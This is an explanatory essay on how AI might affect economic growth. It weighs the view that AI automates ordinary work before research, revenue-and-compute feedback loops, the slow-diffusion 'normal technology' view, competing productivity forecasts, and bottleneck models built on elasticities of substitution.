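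Erdil and Barnett asked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether each needed only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. It classed much of the work as needing more than abstract reasoning. A system that fully replaced a researcher would have to run long projects, coordinate with colleagues, use unfamiliar software and carry out experiments. Erdil and Barnett argue that such a system could already do the work of most shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it greatly speeds up science.

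The classification is weak evidence, because the labels for medical scientists are the authors' guesses and a language model supplied the rest. Some labels are debatable. For example, planning a study is labelled as beyond abstract reasoning, but standardising drug doses and manufacturing methods is not, though it surely depends on laboratory results. In addition, O*NET's ratings measure how important a task is, which may differ from how long it takes.

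Medical science also involves an unusual amount of physical work, and the argument about experiments hardly applies to AI research. The point about long projects and unfamiliar software did apply in early 2025, but agents have since improved a lot at both, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. This suggests that AI research will be one of the earlier jobs to be automated, though not necessarily before office work, which draws on many of the same skills.

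Companies also have a financial reason to automate AI research first. If the first capable agents are expensive to run, a company will use them to replace its most expensive staff, and AI researchers are highly paid. Few laws require a human to do this work. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones if testing them is cheap. But researchers try to do things nobody has done before, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

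Research could also speed up long before AI can do all of it. If AI did six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks for free, and every task used to take equally long, the same scientists could do 1.75 times as much research. Erdil and Barnett reply that programmers and instrument makers have automated parts of research for decades without causing a surge in discoveries. That is a fair warning that the gains may be small, but those tools never took over choosing and interpreting experiments.

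### When researchers are no longer scarce

Growth accounting describes what research has achieved with human researchers. In the discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that human limits have always held research back. A scientist can think hard for only several hours a day, can keep only about ten things in mind at once, and takes 28 years to grow up and train. Similar limits slow the use of discoveries, since only so many people can understand a new method and fit it into an existing business. Better equipment could not remove these limits, so past data may greatly understate what AI researchers could achieve.

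The reader also thought that companies would automate research early because it is so valuable. A company that pays an AI researcher to automate one narrow task gives up the chance to create 100,000 artificial researchers, who could automate 100,000 tasks.

The point about human limits is a good reason to distrust elasticities measured in the past, but it doesn't by itself favour research, because nurses and accountants also have short working days and long training. With constant elasticities, a thousand times as much research would multiply output by about 2.3, or by 8 at the higher figure, while the same increase in labour would multiply it by about 63. The objection therefore holds only if the elasticity for research rises when researchers become abundant. That could happen if discoveries in one field made others much easier to find, but nobody has observed an economy with a thousand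 times as many researchers.

Other readers asked Barnett whether he believed in very advanced AI, and whether he would value an end to ageing and disease more than a rise in output. He answered that he expects AI to match or exceed people in virtually every domain eventually, but that this doesn't make research its most valuable use. He also argued that technological progress takes more than explicit research. It needs roads, tools, power stations and factories as well as scientists, and people have to build and install whatever the scientists design. AI that did all this other work could therefore help a cure arrive sooner without doing any research.

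Barnett then stated the thesis more precisely, claiming that automating research alone would raise economic output significantly less than automating labour broadly outside research. This claim is clear and testable in principle, but economic output leaves out much of the value of better health, as well as shifts in power. A country that used AI mainly for research on weapons, chips and cyberattacks might grow more slowly than its neighbours and still be able to dominate them.

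### How ordinary work could pay for better AI

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more people to run them. A factory owner who keeps buying machines will eventually have nobody left to hire. AI workers would remove this limit, because the owner could use the profits to buy both the machines and the AI that runs them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models of research-driven growth generally predict explosive growth if such AI workers are available.

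Suppose that every $3 worth of machines and AI workers produces $1 of output a year, and that their owners reinvest 30 per cent of this output in more of both. If nothing wears out, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year. It keeps growing at that rate if doubling all the inputs doubles output. But larger economies also support more specialisation, learning on the job and research, so output may more than double. If it rises 2.2-fold with each doubling of the inputs, growth rises from 10 per cent to 11 per cent after the first doubling, 12.1 per cent after the second and nearly 20 per cent after the seventh.

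Growth could therefore accelerate even if research remained a minor use of AI. Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a wide range of models. It finds that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would make the change faster but might not produce it alone. Production would have to be fully automated, because the factory owner would still run out of workers if each machine needed even a few people.

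The same reasoning applies to the AI industry. AI companies spend the revenue from useful models on computing power and data to build better models, which earn more. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI might affect growth, describes a loop in which investment improves AI, better AI automates tasks, and automation raises output, which funds further investment.

Data may be as important as money. A company can generate as many programming exercises as it wants in a data centre, but it can't learn there what makes hotel guests complain or which invoices a supplier will dispute. An AI system used daily at thousands of hotels would collect such information as it worked. If the skills needed for ordinary jobs depend on this information, a company that kept its models in the laboratory would fall behind in those jobs, however good its algorithms were.

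Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The part that runs through better algorithms is still *r* × *s* × *q*, as before. Let *y* be the elasticity of output with respect to AI capabilities, *T* computing power for training, *D* data, *E* computing power for experiments and *K* computing power for running AI researchers. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

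*r* × *s* × *q* + *y* × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] + *q* × *y* × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1.

The middle term covers revenue spent on training and data, which improves models without any new discovery. The last term covers revenue spent on more research. Both contain *y*, so both are zero if better models earn nothing. The formula assumes that 1 per cent more output raises the pace at which companies acquire computing power and data by 1 per cent.

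The result depends heavily on whether output means a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues set ε(C,T) at about 6.5, so extra training would sustain acceleration on its own if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised output by about 15 per cent. GDP is rising by nowhere near that much. But if a company's budget triples while its models gain 15 points, the budget grows by about 7.6 per cent per point, and the training part of the middle term is a little under 0.5. Adding the earlier estimate of just under 0.6 for *r* × *s* × *q* brings the total to slightly above one.

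This is only an illustration, and it probably exaggerates the effect. It assumes that better models caused all of the budget's growth, but some would come from customers learning to use existing models or from investors' enthusiasm. The estimate of 0.6 also depends on a survey answer that is very likely too high. And chip prices would rise much more if a whole industry tripled its purchases than if one company did. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition. Still, a loop between revenue and computing power could matter well before AI noticeably raises GDP.

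*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how research in one sector helps research in others, while higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research but only 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

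In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, software research is fully automated, contrary to the order that Erdil and Barnett expect. But the economic loop also helps offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the simulation doesn't fit the view that AI research comes first either. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

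Feedback loops that involve more of the economy seem to be slower but more dependable. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 per cent that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for making more chips. These figures are judgements, but there is some logic to them, because a second chip factory adds computing power even if nobody has a new idea. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that loops beyond software may take five to 20 years to have their effect, instead of a few months.

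### The money and the chips so far

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. AI companies have grown around threefold a year, with some outliers such as Anthropic.

AI companies finance their spending largely with money from investors, who expect much higher revenue later. This lets the loop run faster than sales alone would allow. But if investors lost confidence, companies would have to cut their spending on chips to what customers pay, even if the models were still improving.

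Revenue also understates how useful the models are. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more from chatbots than AI companies earn. This weakens the loop, because AI companies can't use benefits they don't charge for to buy chips. They might capture more of the value from agents that replace paid staff, since employers already have a budget for that work.

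Local opposition is another obstacle. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after protests from residents, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through over three years.

Such protests fit another prediction by Erdil and Barnett. If AI spreads through ordinary jobs first, several waves of automation will put many people out of work before AI brings explosive growth or major medical advances. Voters would then have strong views about AI by the time it became transformative, and might restrict it.

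Erdil and Barnett expect the change to take years or decades, but they disagree about how long. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median estimate is that American economic growth will pass 5 per cent a year between 2035 and 2040. Erdil's is 2055 to 2060, because he thinks AI will take much longer to master common sense, physical tasks and independent action than mathematics or programming.

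## The view that large change comes only by slow diffusion

Erdil and Barnett disagree by about twenty years over when growth will take off, but both imagine AI workers that a firm can hire much as it would a person. Other researchers doubt that adoption will be so simple. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, which has many uses across many industries but which each industry has to learn to use. They expect large change to come only through slow diffusion, as firms and households reorganise around the technology over decades, and not from any special application, in research or elsewhere.

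Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known statement of this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so the word leaves room for large effects. They expect AI to redefine work about as thoroughly as the industrial revolution did, with people spending more and more of their time directing and controlling AI systems. That may well count as a transformative impact, but they expect it to come gradually and in a way that people can steer.

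The slow-diffusion view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that people should not adopt the view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

### From a new method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns a method into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it can require changes to firms' structure, social norms and laws. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives "extreme personalization" as an example of diffusion. It would come after individuals' first attempts to make simple apps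 with AI.

They think invention can go quickly, although AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. Innovation is slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which provided better data. But developers could expand the driving only a little each round without endangering people, so the process took more than two decades.

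Another example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, such errors are hard to find in complex models, which helps explain why organisations that make decisions about people's insurance or risk of committing crimes still mostly use decades-old statistical methods.

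Adoption depends on habit, and almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Diffusion is slower still, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. A model can't learn from public text why a factory always orders early from one supplier, so every industry, and sometimes every firm, needs its own period of learning.

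Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will automate a large part of the economy all at once. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do, some of it new.

### Electric motors in factories

People who hold this view rely most on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. Electric generators, then called dynamos, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

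In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand near the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little. Later, as the blog post *AI’s three stage revolution* describes, they gave each group of machines its own motor. Each group could then run at its own speed and on its own schedule, and one breakdown no longer stopped the whole factory.

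The largest gains came when engineers designed factories around what electricity made possible. Once each machine had its own motor, it could stand wherever the work required, so owners could arrange the building around a production line. Workers needed more freedom to make decisions, which changed how firms hired and trained them. Industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

A bank that gives its loan officers a chatbot but keeps all its forms, meetings and approvals is roughly where factories were when they had replaced the steam engine with a single large electric motor and kept everything else the same. The comparison is a good reason to expect the biggest gains to come from reorganisation. It is a weaker guide to how long they will take, because electrification had to wait for power stations and wires, and for old buildings to become worth replacing, whereas AI reaches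 its users over existing networks. But *AI as Normal Technology* points out that computers and the internet also took several decades.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have explained how such a delay would appear in official statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year. When it adopts AI, it moves ten people to rewriting procedures, tidying records and training their colleagues. These ten produce nothing that statisticians count, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But the firm now has a better way of working, and if statisticians counted this as an investment, measured productivity might not fall at all.

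Two years later, the ten return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise everyone's output by a fifth, to 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point. The statistics first understate the firm's productivity growth, because they leave out what it was building, and then overstate it, because they include the returns but not the earlier investment. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs well past its old level, so the three economists call the pattern a productivity J-curve.

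The J-curve explains why measured productivity can be poor while firms adopt a valuable technology, but a dip doesn't show that a boom is coming. A firm that spends two years on a useless reorganisation produces the same dip. To tell the two cases apart before any boom, economists would need separate evidence of what the new procedures and training are worth.

### Coding agents

Software engineering is a difficult case for the diffusion view, because agents are especially capable there and few regulations limit their use. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argued that even this case supports the view. They divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer but left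 the other two mostly to people. A slide by Narayanan, described by Fortune (2026), shows the outer layers growing as the middle one shrinks.

Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. AI agents increased the number of lines the developers wrote eightfold, but the number of releases, or finished versions, by only 30 per cent. A simple calculation gives the same result. If writing code took 26 per cent of the work behind a release and agents made it eight times as fast, the whole job would take about 77 per cent as long, and developers could make about 30 per cent more releases. Making the coding instantaneous would raise the gain only to 35 per cent. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on coding, so 26 per cent is plausible. (The calculation treats eight times as many lines as eight times the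 speed, which is generous to the agents if they write longer programs than people do.)

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to compress the outer layers much further. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to do so, and human judgement becomes valuable for harder decisions. That may well keep engineers employed, but software could still improve much faster as AI makes more of the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is currently too unreliable for teams to ship important code without understanding it, but this is a limit on capability that better agents could reduce.

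Anthropic may be an early example of a redesigned factory. Its engineers have increased their output of code by about as much, and METR attributes most of the recent near-doubling of the company's pace to AI. Few firms are as well placed to reorganise around agents, but the example suggests that gains can exceed 30 per cent.

### Two forecasts from one formula

The best-known low forecast of AI's effect on growth comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. That year he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers:

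gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of costs.

Under the formula, if a task accounts for 1 per cent of the economy and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the country can produce about 0.1 per cent more with the same resources. In Acemoglu's estimate, as given in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, AI can affect tasks worth $20 of every $100 of GDP, and automation is profitable for 23 per cent of these, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the $4.60, or about $2.46, and AI saves 27 per cent of that, or 66 cents. The total gain is therefore 0.66 per cent over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

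Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8 per cent, about ten times as much. Each of their inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and replaces his inputs with theirs, one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
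| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

They disagree most about what AI can do. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Acemoglu thinks that most tasks AI can affect are of low value, or that AI can't yet do them reliably. Aghion and Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4 could do with scaffolding, and their results range from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on the assumptions. Agents can now attempt many tasks that the chatbots of 2024 could not, so Acemoglu's 20 per cent is probably too low for the whole decade.

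*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario for the years to 2030. Between the modest and the extreme scenario, the share of tasks AI can affect rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and the share of cases in which people use it rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The second share depends more on diffusion. The total productivity gain over six years is 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. Korinek told Michigan Public that AI which "can do amazing things" will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

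In the modest scenario reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI makes GDP 1.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent larger and unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent. That scenario adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This would roughly triple the recent rate of about 1 per cent, just enough to count as transformative by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition.

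### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only to tasks that people already do. An economist who used it for electricity in 1890 would have counted cheaper lighting and cheaper power for factories, but not radio or the domestic refrigerator. It also assumes that people keep doing those tasks in much the same way. If the saving is measured in an experiment where workers use a chatbot in their usual jobs, the estimate leaves out whatever the firm might gain by reorganising those jobs.

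Acemoglu's forecast gives less support to the diffusion view than it seems to. In David's history, most of the benefit of electric motors came from redesigning factories, which a calculation of fuel savings would have missed. If language models follow the same pattern, the gain will be small at first and much larger later, and Acemoglu's formula can describe only the early gain.

The formula also leaves out faster research, so it can only estimate a one-off gain. Karger and colleagues note that even the larger gains Aghion and Bunel estimate are likely to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

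The formula also leaves out feedback. Its inputs stay fixed for the whole period, so the share of tasks AI affects can't grow when AI improves itself or earns money to pay for better AI. Anyone who thinks these feedback loops are weak can reasonably leave them out, but the low result then isn't evidence that they are weak. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's forecast with scenarios by Korinek in which growth reaches 18 per cent a year. Those scenarios assume far more capable AI, so the two economists are mostly answering different questions.

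### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It asked for forecasts of the American economy, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress and then assuming rapid progress.

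In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, and gave a moderate scenario, in which AI is an effective collaborator, a 47 per cent chance. The table gives their median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

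| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

At 3.5 per cent annual growth, the economy would double in 20 years, rather than 28 at 2.5 per cent. The United States last sustained similar growth after the Second World War. So the median economist thinks that even if AI could do most human work by 2030, its effect by 2050 would fall far short of an industrial revolution. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

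The forecasts are at least consistent with the history. If a technology arrived in 2030 and took as long as electricity to show its full benefits, those benefits would appear around 2070, after the last date the survey's forecasts cover. But economists who base their forecasts on electrification don't provide independent evidence that AI will resemble it. Only about 3 per cent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, although weighting the economists' answers to correct for this made little difference.

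The median forecasts are also very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the typical economist saw an 80 per cent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 per cent. According to the survey's analysis, experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### Barriers that AI could remove

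The most important difference between AI and the technologies in the economists' comparisons is that an AI agent might help to redesign the office where it is used, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. This difference weakens some barriers to diffusion much more than others.

The cost of fitting AI into a business is one of the weaker barriers. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their work. A small garage that can't afford such engineers could afford an agent that did the same job. Staff might also need less training than they do for a new program, because a sufficiently capable agent could read the firm's old emails, use its existing software and ask questions when it got stuck.

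Unwritten knowledge would be a smaller obstacle too. An agent could sit in on a firm's meetings for a year, and if the firm agreed to share that knowledge, copies of the agent could start with everything it had learned. Firms that refused to reorganise might lose business to new ones built around AI. But some experiments would remain slow, such as a shop testing whether a new layout sells more coats in winter.

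Current agents save people work, but they also create it because they still need supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Simon Willison, an experienced developer who is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from this work. They also acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that software companies can now release a new capability to everyone at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still have to change how they work.

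Better AI doesn't remove regulation or liability. A regulator can still require long trials, and a court can still hold a hospital responsible. Some changes also have to wait for a public body to act. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, neither is better off and the case may take longer.

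These barriers are high in medicine, aviation and banking, and low in software, advertising and most office work. Governments can also lower them. If an AI system had a much better safety record than human drivers or doctors, voters might demand access to it, and a country that refused it might miss out on benefits its neighbours got. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the barriers partly as a choice, and say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. A society can choose to keep people accountable for what AI does, but that doesn't mean it will.

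Diffusion matters least inside AI companies, where some researchers expect the change to start. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, therefore considers self-improvement central to the disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't overcome limits in the outside world by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

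Their reply is convincing for hospitals and schools, which would still have to adopt whatever the company developed, but much less so for cyberattacks, because the victims don't have to adopt anything. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI, where a government can be the developer, the customer and the regulator at once.

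## How far bottlenecks limit the gains

Even if every firm could adopt the best AI tomorrow, with no laws or habits in the way, total output would still depend on the work AI couldn't do. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings needs as many bricks and bricklayers as before. A bottleneck is an input or task that AI does not speed up and that limits everything else. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks that economists expect much less growth from AI than its developers do largely because economists regard bottlenecks as serious constraints.

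### One unlimited input

Economists usually study bottlenecks with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Suppose an AI laboratory needs two equally important inputs, experiments (*X*₁) and thinking (*X*₂), and that it starts with one unit of each. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is constant, its research output is

*Y* = [½*X*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*X*₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

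If AI makes thinking unlimited while the number of experiments stays at one, output still has a ceiling when σ is below one. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so the term for thinking shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. Only the term for experiments remains, and output approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2, so output can at most double. The ceiling rises to about 5 at σ = 0.7 and 512 at σ = 0.9, and there is no ceiling when σ is one or above.

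| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Elasticities of 0.5 and 0.9 give fairly similar predictions for the output of a laboratory with ten times as much thinking, but their predictions for unlimited thinking differ by a factor of more than 250. People can therefore agree about nearly everything AI has done so far and still disagree widely about where it leads. Even if the limit on output is high, getting close to it can take an enormous increase in thinking. At 0.9, a million times as much thinking would raise output only about 90-fold.

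These ceilings apply only if the scarce input stays fixed. A laboratory that no longer had to pay for thinking could spend the savings on more experiments, as in the estimates for different fields of science. If thinking had taken half the budget, the laboratory could afford twice as many experiments and every ceiling would double, so the twofold limit would become fourfold and the fivefold limit tenfold.

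A ceiling also allows for a very large change. At 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy takes about 54 years to become five times as large. If AI caused a fivefold rise within ten years, growth would average about 17 per cent a year before it slowed down. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly argues that even if regulation and people's preference for human-made goods keep large parts of the economy from being automated, the temporary gains could be massive. An elasticity below one is thus a good reason to doubt that growth could accelerate indefinitely while some input stays scarce, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will be transformative.

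### Computing power in AI laboratories

The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. A researcher can think of a new training method in an afternoon, but testing it may take thousands of chips for a week. If experiments become scarce, better models add less and less to research effort, which makes it harder for the feedback loop to reach the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

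Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that a similar value in AI research would make any explosion driven by software alone end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well extra thinking could replace them. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research itself, and that its elasticity could be one or more.

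Bottlenecks in a factory may be a poor guide to bottlenecks in a laboratory. Extra factory workers can't press car doors without a machine, but extra researchers might find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly from how laboratories respond to prices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their simplest calculation gave an elasticity of almost exactly 2.6, which means that when researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, laboratories use about 2.6 per cent more computing power per researcher. An elasticity of this size would mean that computing power does not impose a ceiling.

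Their second calculation counted experiments close to the size of the best current models and led to the opposite conclusion. Computing became cheaper per unit, but the models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with more researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

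So the same 27 observations can support either the conclusion that the gains have no ceiling or the conclusion that there are no gains at all. The choice between them matters greatly because, with an elasticity below one, progress could accelerate without more computing power only if each discovery made the next one much easier. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

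The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so the second calculation can't show much about what happens when it does. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, cite a very different breakdown of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with 90 per cent going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

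### Fewer or smaller experiments

The main reply to the computing argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can rule out bad ideas in advance, or design one test that settles several questions. They can also work with small models. If results from a model a thousandth of the usual size reliably predict results at full size, the computing power for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand small ones.

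In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, however, a single improvement of this kind does not remove the bottleneck. It raises the number of experiments the laboratory can run, but that number then stays fixed. To avoid the ceiling, AI would have to keep finding ways to make experiments smaller or more informative.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss important things. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better algorithms have raised the efficiency of initial training about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many of the best ideas work only at large scale, a laboratory that tests everything on small models will discard some of them. It may also be unable to use its discoveries until it has more computing power for training.

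Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers found methods suited to large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the computers they already had. We can't judge from past progress how successful that search would be, because nobody has had to rely on it.

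### Research tasks that still need people

Human researchers could be a bottleneck too. In the simplest growth models, enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds this implausible for AI research, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

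Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can reach at most

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers would achieve alone. At the elasticity Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90 per cent. Learning new tasks therefore raises the ceiling very quickly. But a laboratory reaches the ceiling only if it has enough AI labour, and with a fixed number of computers, that requires getting more work out of each one.

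Self-sustaining acceleration then requires two returns to research to both be above one. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 3.45 doublings of the ceiling and 1.07 doublings of the supply of AI labour. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, both extend below one, so both conditions could fail. Acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, and the supply of AI labour was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them.

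On these estimates, the tasks that only people can do are less of an obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers. But Tadepalli leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so the 49 per cent is not the probability that the whole process would work. Tadepalli also uses METR's time horizons, which cover software and research tasks, to estimate how quickly AI learns new research tasks. If models improve faster at the tasks METR covers than at deciding which research to pursue, the ceiling will rise more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

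### Weak links in the economy

A similar argument applies to the whole economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call bottlenecks "weak links", because output depends most on the tasks that people or machines do least productively. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research appeared earlier.) In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. One review of estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour supports an average of 0.3, while other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than that between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks.

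They find further support in firms' spending on computers. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they became cheaper.

When tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

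(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

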